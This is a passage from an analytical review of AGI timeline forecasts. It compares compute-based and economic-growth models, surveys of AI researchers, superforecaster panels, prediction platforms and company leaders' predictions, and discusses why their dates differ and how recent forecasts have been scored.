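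The averages hide large differences between types of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. If these proportions are typical, the last few tasks to be automated will hold back research, as the economists' models predict. OpenAI cautions that the success rates depend on which tasks its researchers give the agents, and that changes as the agents improve. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work, which would hide some of its progress, or may learn not to give it the jobs it does badly.

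OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team with agents can lose 40% of its people and still do as well as before, the agents have in effect multiplied the output of those who remain by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Anthropic's employees reported a far larger gain, of twelvefold. The two surveys asked different questions about different models, but a forecaster who extrapolates uplift would get very different dates from them.

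People still supply most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with almost all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. OpenAI had warned in an earlier report, also titled *Research acceleration* (September 2026), that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, such as the number of experiments its researchers run.

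*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of whether AI agents can invent. The agents had to find a new training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time and achieved, at best, 15% of the human method's gain. The test used only one invention, and a successful one, so the agents had to match in a single project a result that most human projects don't reach either.

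### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person four hours, and extrapolations for newer models give considerably longer times. From company data on real research work, Naam calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He finds that the benchmark extrapolations are 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments.

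Part of the difference arises because METR times its tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in the relevant area might be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also mostly use tasks that a computer can grade, which tend to be tidier than real work.

A 33-fold gap need not delay the forecasts by much. It equals about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Forecasters had also already allowed for some of the gap. Lifland once required a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task because he thought real programming was harder than the benchmark. Dividing today's horizon by 33 while keeping his ten-year requirement would count the same difficulty twice.

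Naam's claim that the gap is widening is more damaging, because then the benchmark trend gives the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong level. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough check. METR's method assumes that success falls along an S-shaped curve as tasks get longer. Drawing such a curve through each month's two success rates gives these task lengths:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
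|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Agents' performance on real work improves almost as fast as on the benchmark when measured at 50% success, but barely improves at 80%. The 80% figures are much less certain because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than the two-hour minimum in the data, though they agree with Naam's. If the pattern is real, agents are succeeding at some longer tasks while still failing at a persistent share of short ones. This would matter most for a milestone like the Automated Coder, which has to be reliable enough to work without people, and least for a tool whose output a researcher checks.

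### Inputs that nobody has measured

| Input | Models that use it | Best measurement so far | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | Bio Anchors, Full Takeoff Model | Epoch AI: 10.7-fold a year | how long budgets can keep growing |
| Speed-up from partly automated research | Full Takeoff Model, AI Futures Model, Kwa's model | METR: about twofold overall, perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI | whether other companies have seen the same |
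| Share of research tasks that AI can do | Full Takeoff Model, Kwa's model | OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks | how much research nobody delegates |
| Research taste | AI Futures Model | Epoch AI's invention test | how taste translates into faster progress |
| Time horizon | AI Futures Model | METR's benchmark, and company data on real work | how long a horizon full automation requires |

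Several of the most influential inputs have no direct measurement. Nobody can observe how much compute AGI requires until someone builds it. Measuring the effective FLOP gap would require at least agreement on when AI became able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, and researchers have no accepted list of tasks to count. The value of ρ, which sets how much the tasks still done by humans limit output, still comes from studies of older technology.

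AI companies already have the data needed to estimate the returns to software research, r, and the substitution between researchers and compute. Economists need a long record of one company's algorithmic progress, research staff and the compute used for experiments. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how each company split its compute between research and training. METR's staff saw Anthropic's historical figures on algorithmic efficiency, headcount and compute, but Anthropic redacted even the detailed description of that data.

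## Why the models give different dates

Better measurements would narrow the spread of dates, but the models would still disagree because they forecast different events and link their inputs in different ways. For example, Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 20%, while his Full Takeoff Model, published two years later, has a median of 2043 for AI that could automate all cognitive work.

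| Model | Event | Median | Made in | Quantity extrapolated | Feedback loops | What slows or stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's model | infinite world output | 2047 | 2020 | world output since 10,000 BCE | output pays for more of every input | nothing |
| Bio Anchors | a transformative model becomes affordable to train | 2052 | 2020 | chip prices, algorithms, budgets | none | caps on all three |
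| Davidson's semi-informative priors | AGI | after 2100 | 2021 | years, researchers and compute spent so far without success | none | no growth in the model |
| Full Takeoff Model | AI could automate all cognitive tasks | 2043, after a 2.9-year takeoff | 2023 | effective compute | software, chips, economy | tasks left to people, scarce equipment, physical limits of chips |
| *GATE* | AI can do all tasks, including physical ones | 2034 | 2025 | effective compute | software, chips, economy | cost of rapid expansion, limits on efficiency and energy |
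| Davidson and Houlden's model | over three years of AI progress in one year | no date (60% chance) | 2025 | software efficiency | software | limits on efficiency |
| Kwa's model | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 | February 2026 | effective compute | software | tasks left to people, slower growth in chips and staff |
| AI Futures Model | Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 | August 2026 | time horizon, uplift, revenue | software | scarce compute for experiments |

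The AI Futures Project reports the 2034 date for GATE, using its median inputs. Epoch AI doesn't offer that date as a forecast. The last row gives the medians of three forecasters, including their own adjustments. They made these forecasts before METR's study of Anthropic led them to expect faster progress.

### Different events

Most of the forecasts in the table could be right at once, because they are for different events. AI might take over programming in 2028 and 99% of AI research in 2032, become able to do all cognitive work in 2043, and set off an economic explosion that peaks in 2047. The transition from automated programming to the peak of the explosion would then take nineteen years.

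Two dates conflict when one model puts a harder event before another model's easier one. GATE's date for AI doing every task, including physical work, is nine years earlier than the Full Takeoff Model's date for AI doing all cognitive work. GATE also has a stricter compute requirement, but its date can still be earlier because the model starts from newer data and its planner spends far more on AI from the first year.

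Reviews of the field sometimes confuse the events that these models forecast. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists 2043 as Davidson's median for transformative AI, but that date is his median for the automation of all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues describe his takeoff as the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems, but he measures it from the automation of 20% of cognitive tasks to the automation of 100%.

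They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, for example, share a model and an office, but Kokotajlo estimated that AI's research taste would improve at a rate of 3.0, while Lifland estimated 2.1. According to the AI Futures Project, when Lifland's number was put into Kokotajlo's version of the model, the takeoff from Automated Coder to superintelligence took 1.75 years instead of 1. Lifland has since raised his number to 2.3.

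The dates also differ because the forecasts were made at different times. Putting Epoch AI's measured growth rates into the Full Takeoff Model, with no other changes, moves its date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034, which removes most of the gap with Kwa's date of 2032.

### Adding and removing feedback loops

With the same compute requirement of 10^36 FLOP, Bio Anchors gives a date of 2050 and the Full Takeoff Model gives 2044. The Full Takeoff Model adds a feedback loop in which AI contributes to research and economic growth, and this moves the date about six years earlier. The other changes between the models roughly cancel out.

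Six years may seem little for a loop that more than halves the length of takeoff. The reason is that the loop does most of its work late. On Davidson's best guesses, effective compute had to grow by about 7.5 orders of magnitude from the largest training run of 2022 before AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, and by another four before it could do them all. A rough calculation, which ignores any help from AI before the 20% mark, compares three cases:

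| Growth of effective compute | Years to full automation |
|---|---|
| half an order of magnitude a year throughout | 23 |
| twice as fast after the 20% mark | 19 |
| twice as fast from the start | 11.5 |

In 2022, using the wrong growth rate would therefore have caused a larger forecasting error than leaving out a feedback loop. The relative importance of these errors has changed since then, because AI is now much closer to being useful in research.

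Models that include only the software loop have the opposite problem near the end. If returns to software research are too low, progress in these models slows, while in the Full Takeoff Model cheaper chips and a richer economy could keep it going. The AI Futures Model does include a growing supply of chips, but AI doesn't help to design or make them. Brendan Halstead, one of its three forecasters, corrects for this by hand. According to the AI Futures Project, he caps the time from Automated Coder to AI that beats top experts. The cap is two years, five years, ten years or none, with equal odds. He also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for delays that nobody has thought to model.

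Some omissions make a model forecast progress that is too fast. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model assumed that a company could benefit from better algorithms without first training a new AI on them. Adding the training time made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* suggests that limits on how much research can run in parallel could also delay a singularity, even after AI has automated research. Most of the models represent these limits with only a single exponent, λ.

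### Investment and evidence

Training budgets follow a fixed path in Bio Anchors, respond to AI's current capabilities in the Full Takeoff Model, and depend on its expected future earnings in GATE. These rules would produce three different dates even if the relationship between compute and automation were the same. Kwa and the AI Futures Project go back to forecasting compute separately from automation, which is reasonable over a few years but leaves out any investment boom that automation would cause.

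The models also differ in how much they rely on data. Roodman estimated the key exponent in his equation, with a standard error, from twelve thousand years of history, but his model is too simple to be used to study chips or algorithms. The AI Futures Model can be used to study many such details. This added detail makes it easier to see what a forecaster believes, but it doesn't make the beliefs any better supported. The model has 33 parameters, and its developers had to guess most of them. Kwa cut the number to eight, and those are mostly educated guesses too.

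### A forecast from failure alone

Davidson's semi-informative priors model ignores even more detail than Roodman's. Its basic version uses neither a record of world output nor an estimate of the brain's computing speed. It estimates how likely AGI should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI.

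The starting point is a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For AGI, Davidson's preferred version of the rule amounts to

chance of success next year = 1/(n + X)

where n is the number of years of failure so far and 1/X is the chance of success in the very first year. Laplace's own rule sets X at 2. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. Multiplying the chances of failure for the 16 years to 2036 gives 65/81, or 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI.

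But X = 2 means a sensible person in 1956 would have given even odds of AGI within a year. To find a more believable value, Davidson considered other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and inventions that transformed work and society. He settled on a first-year chance of 1/300, with anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 plausible. The chance for 2021 is then 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 4%.

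In this version, 64 years of failure lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/300 to 1/364. The lack of AGI so far is therefore weak evidence against getting it soon. Davidson argues that anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 would have to think that the field should have expected in 1956 that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Years may be the wrong thing to count, since the field now does far more research in a year than it did in the 1950s. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 rises to 8% when he counts growth in research effort instead, and to 15% when he counts growth in compute. He combined the three versions, added a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

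Davidson admits that he chose the weights by intuition, and the model's forecast is the same whether the best AI can barely hold a conversation or can write most of a company's code. He meant the forecast as a starting point to be updated with other evidence, and there is now so much of that evidence that the starting point should count for little.

Roodman's model is also an outside view built at Open Philanthropy, but its median is 2047. His forecast differs from Davidson's because Roodman extrapolates from a long acceleration in economic growth, while Davidson extrapolates from a long run of failures to build AGI. A forecaster who takes the outside view still has to choose which record to use.

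### Pooling the models

In January 2023 Epoch AI tried to combine the existing models. Eight staff members gave each one a weight for how likely its assumptions and method were to be essentially right:

| Model | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
| Timing of past changes in economic growth, after Hanson | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
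| Count of major discoveries in AI | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Copying a human brain in software | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
| Weighted average | 27% | 54% | |

Roodman's work isn't in the table because it contains no explicit AI forecast. The pooled median was 2089, a date that none of the five models gives. It falls between Bio Anchors, with a median of 2052, and models with medians after 2100. Someone who thinks Bio Anchors is either roughly right or useless therefore has no reason to plan for 2089.

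Epoch AI's staff disagreed strongly about the weights, with one person giving Bio Anchors a weight of 0.83 and another giving it 0.14. Applying each person's weights to the table gives a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050 for the first and 16% for the second. Epoch AI warned that the choice of averaging method matters even more than the weights, and that the models don't all forecast the same event. It also pooled a separate group of forecasts based on judgement, using a different formula, and got a median of 2045. Cotra's personal forecast was in that group and her model, Bio Anchors, was in the other, so the two pools weren't independent.

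### When models agree

With newer growth rates, the Full Takeoff Model gives late 2034 and GATE gives 2034, while Kwa's model gives 2032 for a somewhat easier event. The three models are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a date in the early 2030s than three independent forecasts would be. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE both take their compute requirement from Bio Anchors. GATE also uses Davidson's effective FLOP gap, and Epoch AI wrote the code for both models. Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model and took his inputs partly from other timelines models. According to METR's note, he chose a near-term path for compute that matches Epoch AI's estimates.

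Agreement between the models is much weaker evidence when they share inputs. If four models each typically miss by ten years and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by five. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average misses by about nine, so the three extra models add very little. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but an error in Cotra's requirement would push every model that uses it in the same direction.

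Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. The argument has some merit, but people who answer surveys or bet on AI can also read the models, so these sources may not be independent. The rough agreement between the updated Full Takeoff Model and the AI Futures Model is more useful, because the first estimates the compute requirement from the brain and the second from what AI systems have done on programming tasks and at work. However, both models use the same research law and much of the same data on how fast compute grows.

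Independent models can also agree by accident. In 2020, Roodman's model gave a date of 2047 and Bio Anchors gave 2052. The two dates seemed to support each other, and the models had no inputs in common. Since then, slow economic growth has made Roodman's date later, while rapid growth in effective compute has moved the date from Bio Anchors' medium-horizon anchor earlier, to about 2031.

### What sensitivity analysis misses

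A sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result most. This is a good way to find where better data would help. Davidson used one to find that the compute requirement for AGI mattered most, and Kwa found that his date depends mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how quickly better AI leads to more automation. But the analysis can vary only what the equations contain, so it could not have revealed that the old AI Futures Model left out retraining time.

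Forecasts also depend on assumptions that nobody knows they have made. The model behind AI 2027 left out diminishing returns to software research, and its builders admit they hadn't realised this. Lifland and Halstead have both adjusted for similar undiscovered mistakes by guessing how large they are. Lifland now moves his own medians later, and Halstead cut the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

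Building a second model with different equations, as Kwa did, is a better test, but it tests only the assumptions that differ between the two models. Both Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model assume that the share of work AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows by orders of magnitude. If automating the last tasks requires something other than more effective compute, both models will give dates that are too early.

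Sarma and colleagues want outside researchers to challenge the core assumptions of influential models and compare the models' predictions with what happens, as climate modellers and economic forecasters do. They want this work to be independent of the organisations whose future the models forecast.

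## Models compared with expert judgement

Most opinions about when AGI will arrive don't come from formal models. Researchers have collected these opinions through surveys, expert panels and prediction websites, and the dates vary at least as much as the models' dates do.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey is by the research project AI Impacts (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In autumn 2023, it questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Another group estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

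The 69-year gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Both questions also came with instructions to consider only feasibility, not adoption. By comparison, lowering the compute requirement in Davidson's model by five orders of magnitude moved its date by only ten years.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. Thinking about specific hard jobs may have made complete automation seem further off. Some people may also have considered physical work only in the question about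 occupations, or answered it by thinking about when machines would be adopted, despite the instructions.

The answer format also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents estimated the chance of success within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half named the years in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away (about 2057) in the first format and 17 years away (about 2040) in the second. The survey team had no evidence that either format was more accurate, so it weighted them equally. Turning each person's three answers into a curve and then combining the curves takes further judgement, as Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

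These problems affect the dates more than the trend, because AI Impacts has repeated the same questions. The fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, dates from December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

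In 2016 the forecast date for every task was 2061, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, reports a 10% response rate for the latest wave. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from.

Knowing the field doesn't necessarily make someone good at forecasting it. In 2023 the researchers also estimated how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of any one of five inputs. They thought cheaper computing had mattered most and better algorithms and researchers' effort least, though the differences were small. Cotra's largest error was also to underestimate algorithms.

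A newer but much smaller survey gives far earlier dates. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and another 19% within three to five. But 52% said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% of the sample must hold that view while also believing that AGI already exists or is at most five years away.

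### Panels, prediction platforms and company leaders

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a fixed panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

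The median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median member of each group considered 80% likely. For the experts, multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption gives an overall chance of about 40%. Their answers imply that the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s.

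The experts were more optimistic about AI's importance. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its impact would be at least comparable to that of agriculture, a threshold close to the definition of transformative AI. Yet their median answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference comes from comparing an average with a median, since a minority with very high estimates can raise the average.

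An earlier figure from the panel, a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, needs more caution. Commentators still repeat it, but the institute revised its report of the experts' answers after a reader of the panel's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, objected that it misreported them.

The institute's panel forecasts AI, while a group led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve also asked about economic growth, in a survey of 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that respondents expected moderate AI progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Even if AI approached AGI by 2030, everyone except the industry specialists expected growth of no more than 4% a year. GATE's default run has 23% growth in 2027. Much of the difference between these forecasts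 and those of the growth models therefore concerns how capable AI would affect the economy rather than when it will arrive.

Prediction platforms give earlier dates than the panel. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, based on combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can forecast. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (March 2026) puts the Metaculus date for "strong" AGI at about November 2033. In October 2022 the Metaculus date was 2040.

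Company leaders give the earliest dates. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their predictions of human-level AI as 2026 to 2029. ABC Money lists 2026 or 2027 for Anthropic's Dario Amodei and three to five years for Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. These leaders can see unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that, by November 2026, some experts thought even superintelligent AI might arrive the following year.

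| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Median or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | machines can do every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | same | 2047 |
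| Metaculus | by March 2026 | strong AGI | November 2033 |
| Company leaders | 2025 | human-level AI | 2026–2029 |

Of the models, the compute-based ones with updated growth rates are closest to the Metaculus forecast. They give dates in the early 2030s, a decade or more earlier than the expert panel's.

### Superforecasters' inputs for Bio Anchors

Comparing final dates doesn't show why a forecaster and a model disagree. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast questions about catastrophic risks. Some of the questions corresponded to inputs of Bio Anchors, so the forecasters' answers could be compared with the model's inputs. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left her compute requirement unchanged.

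| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (revised in 2022) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

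With these inputs, the chance that someone can afford to train a transformative model by 2050 falls from about 46% to 20%. The median moves from about 2050 to about 2090, with a range from 2065 to after 2100. Slower growth in spending causes most of the change.

The superforecasters' inputs proved inaccurate. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of FLOP per dollar was already outside their 90% range, partly because the question asked for retail prices and large companies get discounts. The cost of the largest training run had also already exceeded their forecast for the end of 2024. GPT-4.5 then cost roughly $400 million, 11 times their forecast. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5.

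The superforecasters' growth rates were further off. Spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows 9% a year, but spending on the largest run has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The superforecasters came closer than Cotra on algorithms, her least accurate input, though their question covered only image recognition. Multiplying their three rates implies that effective compute doubles every year, whereas Epoch AI measured 10.7-fold annual growth.

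Their methods explain some of this. Some used outdated prices and so unknowingly predicted that future chips would cost more than existing ones. Many estimated the cost of the largest training run at the time and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra had started with how much a company might pay for a transformative model. The institute repeated the exercise with a later Epoch AI model in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*. Growth in spending again made the most difference, and the superforecasters' range for it didn't overlap with Epoch AI's, which extended past trends.

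The superforecasters thought even the 2090 date was too early. Cotra's model with their inputs gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their own median answer was 3.75%, even though their question used an easier definition that required world output to exceed its previous peak by only 15%. They gave AGI a 13% chance by the same year, so most of them apparently thought AGI could arrive without such growth, much as Karger's respondents did.

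The forecasters' answers also conflicted with one another. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060. They gave a 3% chance of 15% growth by 2100, which was lower than their figure for 2070. Formal models have a modest advantage here because they can't produce a probability that falls as the deadline gets later.

### Eighteen months of forecasts scored

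Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, but many shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
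|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI assistance | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
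| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, compared with about 2050 in the 2023 survey. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues and Wladawsky-Berger both note that a quarter of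 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040, while another quarter had given 30% or less.

These results are good evidence that most forecasters expected AI's abilities to grow too slowly, but weaker evidence about which group to trust. They cover only eighteen months, and the faster trend since 2024 could alone explain most of the misses. Todd did the scoring alone, and he had a stake in the result because he had argued publicly in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Most of his questions concern benchmarks and revenue. He agrees that forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment and GDP yet.

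The ranking of the groups isn't stable either. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts. Their median date for AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. Both groups expected the task length AI could handle at that success rate to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. It was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and before the survey closed, METR had measured just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

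Todd's scoring is most generous to company leaders. He says someone would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. Taking three times as long as promised adds only a year to a six-month forecast, but the same error would turn a forecast of AGI in three years into nine. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had settled five well-known predictions and marked four as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five is a tiny sample, and the site picks the most prominent predictions, which are unlikely to be typical.

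### Adjusting a model's output

Modelers rarely adopt their models' results unchanged. Davidson, for example, widened the range of his takeoff forecast, which is a sensible way to allow for errors of unknown direction in the equations.

Lifland thought the AI Futures Model's forecast was too early. In December 2025 it gave him a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His experience with the previous model supported the adjustment, since he had moved its date from December 2028 to 2030 and later thought 2030 looked more accurate. But by August 2026 his median was January 2030, earlier than the unadjusted result from December.

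Kokotajlo, by contrast, deferred to the model. His intuition in 2025 was that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, given how much AI had improved in the previous five. The model's estimate was longer. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly adopted the model's estimate, although he had written an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, almost entirely from intuition and thought it had held up well. His median then moved from late 2029 to November 2027 within eight months.

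Both men would have been closer to their later views if they had adjusted less or, in Kokotajlo's case, deferred less. This shows that an adjustment for unknown errors can be as uncertain as the model it is meant to correct. It doesn't show that either method is worse in general, because the milestone hasn't arrived and newer data caused much of the change in their views.

### Discipline or a respectable answer

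The AI Futures Project argues that a forecaster can't weigh dozens of considerations reliably without some quantitative framework, and that building one shows which considerations matter. Its best guess is that extending measured trends has a better record than intuition alone. It cites Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who in about 2000 used the brain's processing speed to predict AGI in the late 2020s. Their prediction now looks far better than most opinions of the time. However, people remember the old forecasts that still seem plausible, and Moravec used much the same method to predict AGI in 2010.

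Sceptics suspect that the discipline a formal model imposes on judgement is partly an illusion. When many inputs are uncertain, the model's builder has wide freedom in choosing their values, and may recheck them if the resulting date seems absurd but not if it seems respectable. On this view, if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, she might have raised some other number, even without meaning to steer the result, and still arrived at around 2050. Her later revision adds to the suspicion, because in 2022 she moved her median to 2040 mainly after further thought and discussion rather than in response to new events, and opinion around her was moving the same way.

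The case against Cotra is weak on the rate of algorithmic progress, the input that mattered most. When she wrote, there was almost no research on it besides her main source, and using that source's rate unchanged would still have made the date much too late. The case against her anchor weights is harder to dismiss. Choosing short horizons over medium ones would have made the date about eleven years earlier, and no measurement in 2020 could have ruled out either choice.

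Having outsiders choose the inputs would make this kind of tuning harder, but the 2022 tournament shows that it doesn't guarantee better numbers. The stronger argument for models is that other people can find and replace a bad input. Once Epoch AI had measured the growth of effective compute, anyone could correct Cotra's calculation, but they can't do the same for the survey's 2116 because the researchers gave their dates without their reasoning.
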